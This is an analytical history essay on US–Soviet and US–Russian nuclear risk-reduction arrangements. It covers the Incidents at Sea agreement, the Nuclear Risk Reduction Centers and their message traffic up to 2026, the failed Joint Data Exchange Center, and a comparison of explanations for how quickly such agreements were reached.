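Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, has questioned the usual view of INCSEA as a model. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he used American records of the negotiation to argue that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other military and political aims. In his view, the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between them.

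The American documents support his first point. When Nixon ordered a study in February 1971, he asked officials to pay particular attention to military and intelligence factors. The Americans then rejected fixed distances, partly to protect their intelligence gathering, and kept submarines out of the agreement. Soviet naval officers wanted prestige as well as safety. These self-interested motives may explain why the agreement lasted, since each navy got something it valued and would have lost it if the agreement had collapsed.

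Zhang's second point is also largely true. The two navies kept following each other, and did so more often in the 1980s. But a destroyer that watches a carrier from a safe distance is much less likely to start a war than one that cuts across its bow, so changing the form of the confrontation was very useful. His criticism is stronger against people who expect rules of conduct to improve relations in general. INCSEA operated for nearly two decades of the Cold War, during which relations both improved and got much worse.

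A stronger objection would be that rules that make close surveillance safer might encourage more of it. The greater contact between the two navies in the 1980s would be consistent with this, but Winkler attributes it to changes in American policy and strategy, and there is no sign that INCSEA prompted those changes.

### The agreement since 2014

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took its place in INCSEA. The two sides have not held the yearly reviews every year, and some breaks have lasted several years. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted cooperation between the two militaries, but the navies still met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 and in Washington in July 2019.

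The U.S. and Russian navies skipped their annual consultations in 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The meeting fell on the forty-ninth anniversary of the agreement's signing, nine months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

There was no sign of a celebration on the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022. Winkler wrote that the war in Ukraine could justify withdrawing from several of Russia's incidents-at-sea agreements, but argued for keeping the American one because its negotiators had designed it for times of tension. Public sources don't make clear whether the two navies have held a review since 2021 or whether their attachés still exchange complaints, and an agreement can remain legally in force after the contacts that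 make it work have stopped.

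## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1981 to 2026

INCSEA gave the two navies a channel that did not depend on their leaders. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to create another for nuclear weapons, with a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) in each capital. The senators who proposed the centers wanted joint American and Soviet staffs who would help control crises. The centers that the governments built mainly exchanged messages, and they kept running after several of the treaties they served had ended.

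### What the senators wanted

William Perry, a former Pentagon official who later became defence secretary, had experienced a false alarm. A computer fault at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles heading towards North America, had produced a warning of a large Soviet attack. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, an account of meetings at Stanford University in 1983, he described a center with two stations, one in each capital, where staff from both countries would work together.

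The idea already had support in the Senate. In 1982 Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner, who had led the American delegation in the INCSEA talks ten years earlier, proposed an amendment to a defence bill. It required the Pentagon to study several ways of making a nuclear confrontation less likely, including "crisis control centers". The Pentagon's answer came in April 1983, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarises it. The Pentagon favoured four smaller measures, among them facsimile for the hotline and a separate link between the two militaries. It called a US–Soviet center premature, for three reasons:

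- Soviet staff could use it for spying and for spreading false information.
- It would add a layer to decision-making and slow the government down when speed mattered most.
- It would give Moscow a legitimate way into any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group. Its members included Perry, former defence secretary James Schlesinger and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft. In its report of 23 November 1983, the group called for a center in each capital, open around the clock and in direct contact with the other. Each center would at first host liaison officers from the other country, as a step towards joint staffing.

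Nunn introduced a resolution supporting this plan on 1 February 1984, and the Senate passed it later that year. The resolution listed five possible functions. The centers could discuss what to do if a third party used a nuclear weapon, and stay in close contact if one threatened to. They could share information about groups trying to acquire nuclear weapons or materials, and about military activities that might look threatening in a crisis. They could also hold a continuing discussion of nuclear doctrine and forces. Of these, only sharing information about military activities resembles what the centers ended up doing. Moscow had already suggested cooperation against third parties in 1970, but Kissinger had deflected the suggestion.

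### The war scares of 1983

The working group finished its report during the dangerous autumn of 1983. On 26 September, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007, the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November, Soviet officials misread the NATO exercise Able Archer.

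Nunn and Warner had proposed the centers in 1982, before these crises, but Rose Gottemoeller and Daniil Zhukov say the crises led the senators to sponsor the resolution. Their paper, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), is the fullest account of the centers, and Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. But American leaders did not know in 1983 how frightened the Soviet leadership was, and as Gottemoeller and Zhukov note, US intelligence agencies examined the matter thoroughly only in 1990. The Foreign Relations Committee gave other reasons for the resolution in May 1984: regional conflicts, state-sponsored terrorism and strained relations with Moscow. The airliner had contributed to the strain, but the committee mentioned neither the false alarm nor Able Archer in its report.

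The scares may have mattered more in Moscow. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official who later became Mikhail Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary in 1983 that the world could perish because one superpower leader had a nervous breakdown. Gorbachev was the Soviet leader who agreed to the centers, but the diary doesn't show that Chernyaev's alarm led to the agreement.

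### From Geneva to the opening

The Reagan administration at first wanted to explore its own four measures before taking up the proposal. It had changed its mind by the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to have experts study the idea. The dates of the later meetings come from the State Department's official history of the agreement.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
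|---|---|---|
| Nunn introduces the Senate resolution | 1 February 1984 | – |
| Reagan and Gorbachev agree to expert talks | 21 November 1985 | 659 |
| First experts' meeting | 5 May 1986 | 165 |
| Second experts' meeting | 25 August 1986 | 112 |
| First round of negotiations | 13 January 1987 | 141 |
| Delegations reach agreement | 4 May 1987 | 111 |
| Signature in Washington | 15 September 1987 | 134 |
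| Centers begin formal operations | 1 April 1988 | 199 |

The experts and negotiators met for only six days in all. Most of the remaining time was spent persuading officials in both capitals. The Pentagon was "downright hostile" because it expected Soviet espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987), and the State Department was unenthusiastic. American officials said the Kremlin also worried about losing secrets through the center in Moscow.

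Three months after the signing, the centers still did not exist. The two governments had not settled the technical details of the link, and American agencies had spent months arguing over which of them would house the American center. They chose the State Department only in late November 1987. The Pentagon already housed the hotline terminal but resisted taking the new office, because Soviet liaison officers would be allowed to visit it.

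### Why there were two separate centers

The negotiators considered joint staffing but gave it up as impractical because the centers would also contain sensitive equipment, such as military communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. Each government would staff and run its own center. The two governments tried joint staffing again in 2000, when they agreed on a shared missile-warning center that never opened.

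The final design met all three of the Pentagon's objections. Soviet officers would not work in the American center, and the official history states that neither center was intended to manage crises, so they could not slow a decision or give Moscow an automatic part in one. The Pentagon may have influenced the design, since Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was one of the two heads of the American delegation (White House, 1987).

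Some American commentators suspected that the administration had deliberately shrunk the senators' idea to limit the influence of Congress. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports from the time indicating that the American delegation suggested several roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only.

The senators' supporters also lost less than it seems. Blechman and Krepon, who favoured the centers, had expected in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986) that most of the work would be technical and take place before a crisis, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out. But the agreement left out nuclear accidents, which the senators had wanted the centers to report. It moved only the missile-launch notices under the 1971 and 1972 agreements to the new link, so accident warnings were still to be sent over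 the hotline.

### How a center works

The American center opened in a room on the seventh floor of the State Department. It had 17 staff and four computers (two for sending, one for receiving and one in reserve), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Each shift included communications specialists and people who knew Russian. A diplomat ran the office from day to day, with an air force colonel as his deputy. The Soviet center was in the Ministry of Defence under a general, who also ran arms inspections.

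The link was a near copy of the modernised hotline, with the same kind of satellite circuits, facsimile machines and encryption. The United States again supplied the equipment and the Soviet Union paid for it. Unlike in the 1984 hotline agreement, each government provided key material to the other from the start.

Each center writes in its own language. American watch officers translate an incoming message immediately and send it to the agencies that need it. The operators test the line every two hours, with a person answering at each end. Representatives of the two centers are supposed to meet at least once a year, as the navies are under INCSEA.

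Heads of government use the hotline, and they decide each time whether to write. The centers serve everyone below them. The governments agree beforehand when a center must send a notification and what it must contain, so the officer on duty can send it without a decision from above. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such messages as "in essence preauthorized". In the spring of 1988, American and Soviet specialists agreed on more than three dozen standard message formats for a single treaty.

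### Notice of missile launches

The clearest example of how this works is the agreement the two governments signed on 31 May 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Earlier agreements had left gaps, according to the official history in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). The 1971 agreement covered only some launches, and under INCSEA a government could warn ships and aircraft away from part of the ocean without saying that the danger was a missile.

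Reagan had proposed notice of all launches in 1982, as part of the talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). By 1988 both delegations had written similar clauses into the draft, but the treaty was still three years from signature. In May the Americans suggested a separate agreement on launches, and the two governments signed it that month, again taking a measure they agreed on out of a slow negotiation.

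Suppose that the United States plans to test a missile from California over the Pacific.

1. At least a day ahead, the American center sends a notice with the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads will come down.
2. The Moscow center, inside the defence ministry, translates the notice and should pass it to the officers who watch for missiles.
3. The notice is valid for four days from the planned date. If bad weather delays the launch until the third day, the Americans need not write again.
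4. When Russian sensors detect a missile, the officers can compare it with the notice. One missile from the announced area is what they expected to see, and several from somewhere else would be alarming.

The government planning the launch decides how large an impact area to announce. For a submarine launch, it only has to name the sea or quarter of an ocean the missile will be launched from, because a precise position would expose the submarine. A notice doesn't prove that a launch is harmless, but the sender has a strong reason to be accurate, because a test that looks like an attack endangers the country conducting the test.

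Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry before it launched a research rocket in 1995, but for reasons that are still unknown, the notice never reached the crews who watched for missiles. The rocket alarmed them, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the center was in the defence ministry, but the notice could also have been lost between two offices of that ministry.

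### Treaties fill the channel

The centers had almost nothing to do at first. The American one opened on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). It sent its first treaty notification on 6 April. At the tenth anniversary, an American official said that the launch agreement required this notification (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (NRRC) 10th Anniversary*, 1998), but the two countries did not sign that agreement until eight weeks after the notification was sent. The notification was probably a launch notice under one of the older agreements.

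The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect on 1 June, and the first Soviet notification arrived the next day. The treaty banned a class of missiles and let each country's inspectors watch the other destroy them. Both governments had to notify each other of inspectors' arrivals, missile movements and much else. By the end of 1988 the two centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, almost all under the INF Treaty. Without it, they might have had little to do in their first years except test the line.

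START, signed in 1991, added much more traffic. That year the American center joined a network that carries military data among European governments, and in 1997 it began handling messages about chemical weapons. It handled 15,000 notifications that year, under nearly 20 agreements. The Russian center also exchanges notices with China under agreements of 1996 and 1997 on troops near their border.

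Gottemoeller and Zhukov got figures for 2017 to 2022 from the center's director, Jody Daniel. The European column combines figures for a treaty on conventional forces and the Vienna Document, an agreement on sharing military information. The Open Skies Treaty allows unarmed observation flights, and the United States left it in November 2020.

| Year | New START, received | New START, sent | European agreements, both directions | Open Skies, both directions |
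|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,834 | 1,001 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,942 | 647 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,942 | 1,004 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,081 | 578 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 2,201 | – |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,496 | – |

By 2022, New START accounted for about two fifths of the American center's messages and the European agreements for half. The remaining nuclear agreements with Russia produced very few. Two old treaties on underground explosions together generated 16 messages a year.

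Either government may also send a message that no agreement requires. The best-known case came on 11 September 2001, after the terrorist attacks. American forces had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, and the military link to Moscow from the damaged Pentagon was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the center tell Moscow about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia." The message removed any doubt with little effort, though the Russians might have understood anyway, since President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day. Armitage could send it because the center was in his department and its staff were at work.

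### Cyber incidents and the warning of 2016

In June 2013 the two governments extended the channel to cover cyber incidents. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) announced confidence-building measures in this field after two years of talks. The White House wanted to reduce the chance that "a misunderstood cyber incident could create instability or a crisis", according to its fact sheet, as quoted by SecurityWeek. The centers were an obvious choice for such messages because they were secure, always staffed and already trusted by both governments.

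The extension was technically easy, but the governments made little use of it. According to the director's figures, there were 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including messages to and from European countries, compared with almost 12,900 notifications under New START. The difference is mostly because New START required both governments to report specific events, whereas a cyber notification depends much more on whether a government wants to raise an incident. Adding a new technology to the list, whether computer networks or AI, therefore does not by itself lead governments to send more messages.

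Cyber incidents also reverse the usual direction of a message. A country about to launch a missile notifies the other because it wants the other to know, but after a cyberattack the victim sends the message and the attacker has strong reason to deny responsibility. The channel would work well for an accidental or misunderstood incident, such as when criminals in one country attack the other's power stations and are mistaken for soldiers.

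Before the 2016 American presidential election, the United States warned Russia to stop something it believed Russia was doing on purpose. This differed from messages that explained a government's own conduct or asked about a puzzling event. The centers could deliver the warning quickly and leave a written record, but they could not make it more persuasive. It is also hard to judge whether the warning worked. If Russia held back from some further step, the warning may have been the reason, or Russia may never have planned to take that step.

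After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers got into government computers through a software supplier, the Americans similarly used the European network to send its members information about the incident. This was the first use of that network's cyber notifications. In 2021 the American office became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a name that reflected how much of its work was no longer nuclear.

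### After the suspension of New START

The United States and Russia kept exchanging New START notifications after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They exchanged 2,073 that year, more than in 2021 and nearly as many as in 2020. The notifications, which included movements of nuclear forces, continued while Putin was raising the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces.

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. Hoping that Russia would return, the United States kept sending notifications on its own until June. By then the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 messages under the treaty.

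Both governments promised to keep using the centers for launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In 2023 Daniel confirmed that operators were still sending test and maintenance messages several times a day. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, also said the two countries were periodically testing their channels.

New START's expiry in February 2026 did not end the agreements of 1987 and 1988, which have no end date and require twelve months' written notice from either government before it can leave. The centers and the duty to announce launches therefore remain on paper. The two treaties on underground explosions would add 16 messages a year if both governments still observed them. There is little public evidence on traffic since the expiry, so it is uncertain how fully the two governments carry out these duties. Even if they carry out all of them, the nuclear notices have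 fallen from about 2,000 a year to 16 plus one for each launch.

### Whether routine use keeps a channel alive

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers made communication a habit in both governments, and that this habit kept the channel open when other contacts lapsed after 2022. In their view, years of routine messages ensure that someone will pick up an urgent one and get it to the right people quickly.

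The centers' early history supports them best. Without the INF Treaty, neither government had much reason to staff an office day and night. Nikolai Chervov, a Soviet general, told Warner in December 1987 that the centers would become active when the Senate approved the treaty. Once the centers had trained staff and agreed formats, each later agreement could use them with little extra work.

The centers' survival is weak evidence that a crisis channel needs heavy traffic. The hotline carried almost nothing but tests for its first four years, yet it worked within minutes when Kosygin used it in June 1967. Regular tests seem to be enough to keep the equipment working and the operators at their desks. Heavy traffic also did not protect the agreements that required it. The United States left Open Skies after exchanging about a thousand messages under it in 2019, and Russia suspended New START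 after twelve years of daily notices.

The launch notices that continued after 2023 protect the country that sends them, and they are required by a separate agreement that does not lapse when an arms treaty does. Self-interest and this legal duty are at least as good an explanation as habit for why the notices continued. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty that generated much of the channel's traffic, may be inclined to credit regular use.

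Regular use probably affects how well the channel works more than whether it survives. Officers who translate several notices a day will spot an odd one sooner than officers who see one a month, and they will know whom to call. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate and pass on routine messages. If the centers became slower after 2023 while the tests went on as before, that would be good evidence that a channel needs real traffic as well as tests.

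## How fast the agreements were, and why

The hotline fits fairly well with the common view that a crisis frightened governments into making the Cold War risk-reduction agreements quickly, but the other three agreements fit it poorly. The dates below start from the first formal proposal that led to talks.

| | Hotline | Accidents Measures Agreement | INCSEA | NRRCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual candidate for the trigger | Cuban missile crisis, over by 28 Oct 1962 | None | USS Walker collisions, 10–11 May 1967 | War scares of autumn 1983 |
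| First formal proposal | 12 Dec 1962 | Early July 1970 | 16 Apr 1968 | 1 Feb 1984 |
| Agreement to talk | 5 Apr 1963 | 9 July 1970 | 10 Nov 1970 | 21 Nov 1985 |
| Signature | 20 June 1963 | 30 Sept 1971 | 25 May 1972 | 15 Sept 1987 |
| First working day | 30 Aug 1963 | 30 Sept 1971 | 25 May 1972 | 1 Apr 1988 |
| Days from proposal to agreement to talk | 114 | A few | 938 | 659 |
| Days from then to signature | 76 | 448 | 562 | 663 |
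| Days from signature to first working day | 71 | 0 | 0 | 199 |

The count for the NRRCs starts with Nunn's Senate resolution, which urged the Reagan administration to act, so the US government's own decision-making accounts for much of that wait. The count for the Accidents Measures Agreement starts with the Soviet note to Kissinger, and starting with the opening of SALT would add about eight months. That agreement and INCSEA show no gap after signature because their rules applied at once and needed no new office or equipment.

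### Which agreements came out of a crisis

The United States proposed a hotline 45 days after the missile crisis ended. The two governments signed the agreement 190 days later and opened the link 71 days after that. Ten months in all was fast, but the hotline was only partly a product of the crisis, because Washington had offered a similar link in April 1962, six months before the crisis. Counting from that offer, the agreement took 428 days to sign.

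No crisis led to the Accidents Measures Agreement, and its pace was moderate. Washington proposed talks eleven months after the Walker collisions. INCSEA took another 49 months, 31 of which Washington spent waiting for Moscow to accept the talks. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that two collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971, made the need for action obvious. But the second happened eleven months after Moscow had accepted, so it can't explain either government's decision to hold talks. It is easy to attribute an agreement to a crisis in hindsight, especially when incidents are frequent.

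The agreement to create the NRRCs took more than three and a half years from the Senate resolution to signature. It did not originate in a crisis, since the senators had the idea before the war scares.

### Agreements that stalled

Four successes can't show why agreements succeed, because failed negotiations may have had the same advantages. One that failed, the conference on surprise attack that opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, had few of them. Experts from ten countries met for more than five weeks without settling their agenda. When they adjourned on 18 December, the Soviet side wanted to resume on 5 January and the Western side would not fix a date, according to *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*.

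The Western delegations wanted control posts on Soviet soil to watch for signs of an attack. Vassily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, said the posts were for collecting military information. His government wanted any measures to be combined with steps towards disarmament, and called it useless to consider surprise attack without such steps, according to Soviet statements collected by the CIA (1958). Washington also worried about inspection. In a report published by the National Security Archive, an American working group weighed the danger of telling inspectors too much against the danger that an enemy would hide weapons.

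A new crisis did not help the talks. On 27 November, while the experts were still arguing over their agenda, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from Berlin.

Washington and Moscow agreed in 2000 to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center, but it never opened. This failure is more useful to study because the center had nearly everything in its favour. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had agreed to share information about missile launches more than three and a half years after the scare over the Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. According to a Clinton Library guide to its records, talks on how to do this stalled over technical details. They stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo.

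The United States and Russia returned to the idea of a shared missile-monitoring center because they feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian military personnel worked beside Americans at a temporary center in Colorado, and the operation went well. The deadline was fixed, which may be why the temporary center opened on time and the permanent one did not.

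Clinton and Putin signed the agreement for the permanent center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. American and Russian officers would work there together and share their countries' satellite and radar detections in near real time. The plan was to convert an old school building for $7 million and finish by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) specifies the building's street address, the languages of the signs on each side of the outer wall, and the format for reporting the minute of a launch. But it left the governments to agree later on taxes, customs duties, and liability for damage. Apart from design work, construction could not begin until an agreement on liability was in force.

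A year later these questions were still holding up the work. Russia wanted the Americans to pay tax on the equipment they brought in and to accept liability for the construction, according to a Pentagon official in a Fox News report (2001). The tax on part of a $7 million project cannot have been large, but American officials feared setting a precedent that would cause trouble elsewhere. The inauguration of George W. Bush had also effectively suspended the project, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*. Admiral James Ellis, an American commander, later named cost-sharing and liability as unresolved issues, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*.

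In the autumn of 2006 the two governments resolved a similar dispute over taxes and liability for another project, and American officials hoped to use the same solution for the center. But by then a bigger dispute had begun over an American plan to put missile interceptors in Poland. In April 2007 two Russian officials said the center's future now depended on that plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (2007). Collina (2010) reported in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* that the center still did not exist, though the two presidents had again promised to share launch data.

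The tax dispute could have been resolved, but it delayed the center until a more serious reason not to build it arose. The NRRCs had avoided such a dispute because each government ran its own office at home, and the hotline memorandum had settled the hotline's costs in advance. Russian officials may also have wanted the center less than they said. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not trust American data when relations were tense, and he recommended helping Russia repair its own warning system instead.

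India and Pakistan had a much worse scare in the winter of 1986–87, when a huge Indian exercise called Brasstacks led Pakistan to move its own forces and both armies ended up near the border. The two governments agreed within weeks to start pulling troops back. The obvious longer-term remedy was to give notice of large exercises, but they did not sign an agreement to do so until April 1991, after another crisis in 1990. They signed a promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations at the end of 1988, but their leaders had already agreed to that orally in December 1985, a year before Brasstacks.

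### The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war

On 22 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War at a summit in Washington, more than a year after the Soviet government had presented a draft to Kissinger. The agreement set no limits on weapons and required no inspections, but its subject was very broad and the two governments wanted different things from it.

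Kissinger believed the Soviet draft was meant to make the United States renounce the use of nuclear weapons, which NATO relied on to deter a Soviet attack with conventional forces. The White House and the Kremlin spent more than a year changing the draft, with British officials helping the Americans redraft it. In the final text, both governments promised to act with restraint and to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear war arose. Kissinger later doubted the result had been worth the effort.

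Four months after it was signed, the 1973 agreement did not prevent Brezhnev's threat to act alone in the Middle East or the American alert, though it may have influenced the messages that followed. It gave leaders a duty to consult, which was hard to distinguish from what they would have done anyway, whereas the hotline's telegraph cable at least gave them something new to use in such a crisis.

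### Two agreements that imposed limits

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Three governments negotiated it in ten days, from 15 to 25 July, after eight years of efforts, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. (The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts twelve days.)

Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, attribute both the treaty's delay and its later speed mainly to the issue of inspections. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which Washington could not accept. Later talks on a complete ban stalled because the United States demanded inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as spies. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban only atmospheric tests, since other countries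 could detect those from outside the testing country, but Moscow rejected the offer.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed much the same thing, adding tests in space and under water. The negotiators had a text 23 days later and signed the treaty on 5 August, 46 days after the hotline memorandum. An agreement that restricts weapons therefore need not take much longer than one that sets up a hotline.

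Reaching agreement quickly meant leaving underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The National Security Archive describes the treaty as a sign of the deeper failure to ban all tests, and says it made underground explosions routine. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them an extensive programme of underground testing.

SALT I, the first round of the strategic arms talks, lasted from November 1969 to 26 May 1972. The two arsenals were hard to compare. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States kept 1,054 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet total rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks. But the Americans were fitting their missiles with several warheads each, and they had more long-range bombers.

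The negotiators also disagreed about which weapons to count. Moscow wanted to include American nuclear weapons in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and Washington refused because of its commitments to NATO. Pulcini, in *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, says the talks were close to failing until the end and succeeded partly because their aims were limited. The agreement on offensive weapons capped missile launchers for five years but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads. Each government would use satellites and similar means to check the other's compliance, so neither had to admit inspectors.

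The SALT I talks lasted 30 months, longer than any of the four risk-reduction agreements, which took between two and a half months and 22 months once both governments had agreed to talk. INCSEA's figure of 49 months is counted from the American proposal. On the same basis, SALT I took more than five years, because Johnson had proposed talks on strategic weapons early in 1967.

### Testing the explanations

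The next table applies seven common explanations to these cases, which are listed by date. It leaves out India and Pakistan because their governments and circumstances were so different. Entries marked "partly" are a matter of judgement. For example, the 1995 rocket frightened Moscow much more than Washington.

| Case | Shared scare | Proposal already on the table | Narrow subject | No limit on arms or tests | No inspectors | In force on signature | Summit deadline |
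|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise-attack conference, 1958 (failed) | No | No | No | Disputed | No | – | No |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| INCSEA, 1972 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SALT I, 1972 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
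| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NRRCs, 1987 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 (never opened) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Joint Data Exchange Center fits these explanations at least as well as the hotline does, yet it never opened. The conditions they describe may make an agreement easier to sign, but they do not guarantee that anyone will carry it out.

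A shared scare may speed up a decision on an existing proposal without doing much to produce a new one. The best evidence is from 1963, when Moscow accepted a hotline and a limited test ban within three months of each other, having let both proposals lapse before the missile crisis. The Indian and Pakistani promise of 1988 followed the same pattern. After the Walker collisions and the 1995 rocket, there was no existing proposal to take up, and agreement took years. A scare isn't necessary either, as the Accidents Measures Agreement shows.

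**Making a proposal in advance** takes little effort and seems to help, but only if both governments can accept its contents. The Soviet draft of 1972 probably slowed the agreement of 1973, because the Americans had to remove its main idea. In 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan made an offer close to what Khrushchev proposed in 1963, but it took 22 months for him to change his mind.

All four risk-reduction agreements were narrow, and the test ban succeeded after the governments had narrowed it. The 1973 agreement was broad, took a long time to negotiate, and required almost nothing of either side. But negotiators usually narrow a subject by removing whatever they can't agree on, so narrowness is partly a result of the bargaining. They left submarines out of INCSEA and underground explosions out of the test ban, and both omissions were important.

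Agreements may have been faster to reach when they didn't limit arms. SALT I fits this explanation, since it took longer than the others once talks had begun. The test ban does not fit. The difficulty of checking for secret tests slowed the earlier talks, and when that problem went away, negotiators agreed on the limit in ten days.

The absence of inspectors is the best-supported explanation for the speed of the agreements. None of the agreements in the table that the governments signed provided for inspectors on the other country's soil, and the 1958 conference, where the West wanted them, could not even settle an agenda. The test-ban talks are especially helpful because they allow a comparison within one negotiation. The governments and the subject stayed the same, but the talks progressed after the demand for inspectors was dropped. Other things had changed too, including the missile crisis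 and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China. Agreements that include inspectors are also possible, as the INF Treaty of 1987 shows, although that treaty took six years of interrupted talks.

The hotline agreement entered into force on signature and did not need the Senate's consent, but engineers still took 71 days to build the line. The test ban treaty, which did need consent, entered into force 66 days after it was signed. When the Senate is willing, an executive agreement seems to save about two months. Its greater benefit is avoiding the risk that a treaty never gets the Senate's consent. Carter signed SALT II, a strategic arms treaty, in 1979, and the Senate never voted on it.

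Using specialists as negotiators seems to explain little of the agreements' speed. The naval officers' meetings took up little more than 1 per cent of the time between the proposal of the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) and its signature. For the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), meetings took up less than half of 1 per cent, so faster negotiators could have saved very little time in either case. Averell Harriman, who led the American team at the test-ban talks in Moscow, was a diplomat, and Soviet specialists in underground testing were absent. The 1958 meeting, officially a conference of experts, was the most complete failure of these negotiations.

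The Moscow summit of May 1972 helps explain why INCSEA and SALT I, which had started years apart, were signed within a day of each other. But a summit sets a deadline only for signing, so leaders can sign a text that leaves difficult questions open. That is probably part of what went wrong with the Joint Data Exchange Center. The temporary center in Colorado, by contrast, had to be working by a fixed date, which put pressure on both governments to settle the practical details.

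### How much the cases can prove

Most of the delay came before the negotiators met. Waiting for both governments to agree to talk took 60 per cent of the time between proposal and signature for the hotline, 63 per cent for INCSEA and half for the NRRCs. None of the seven explanations directly explains why a government that has ignored a proposal for years decides to accept it. Saying that Moscow or Washington finally wanted an agreement only restates that it accepted.

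The explanations are also hard to separate. Each of the seven conditions can be present or absent, which gives 128 possible combinations, and the table has only nine cases. All four risk-reduction agreements had a narrow subject, set no limits on arms, involved no inspectors and entered into force on signature. Nobody can tell from those four which of these conditions made them fast, or whether any one would have been enough alone.

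The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians write about agreements that governments signed and a few prominent failures, but rarely about proposals that officials shelved. Those proposals may also have been narrow and easy to check. If many were, these advantages of the hotline and INCSEA would look much less important.

Given those limits, the two strongest explanations for a quick agreement are that it needs no inspectors on the other country's soil and that both governments already know of an acceptable proposal. A third condition, that each government can carry out its share at home without the other's permission, deserves more attention than it usually gets. The hotline and the NRRCs met this condition, and the Joint Data Exchange Center did not. That contrast is the main evidence for the third condition, but the center also faced a war over Kosovo, a change of American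 president and the dispute about missile defence.

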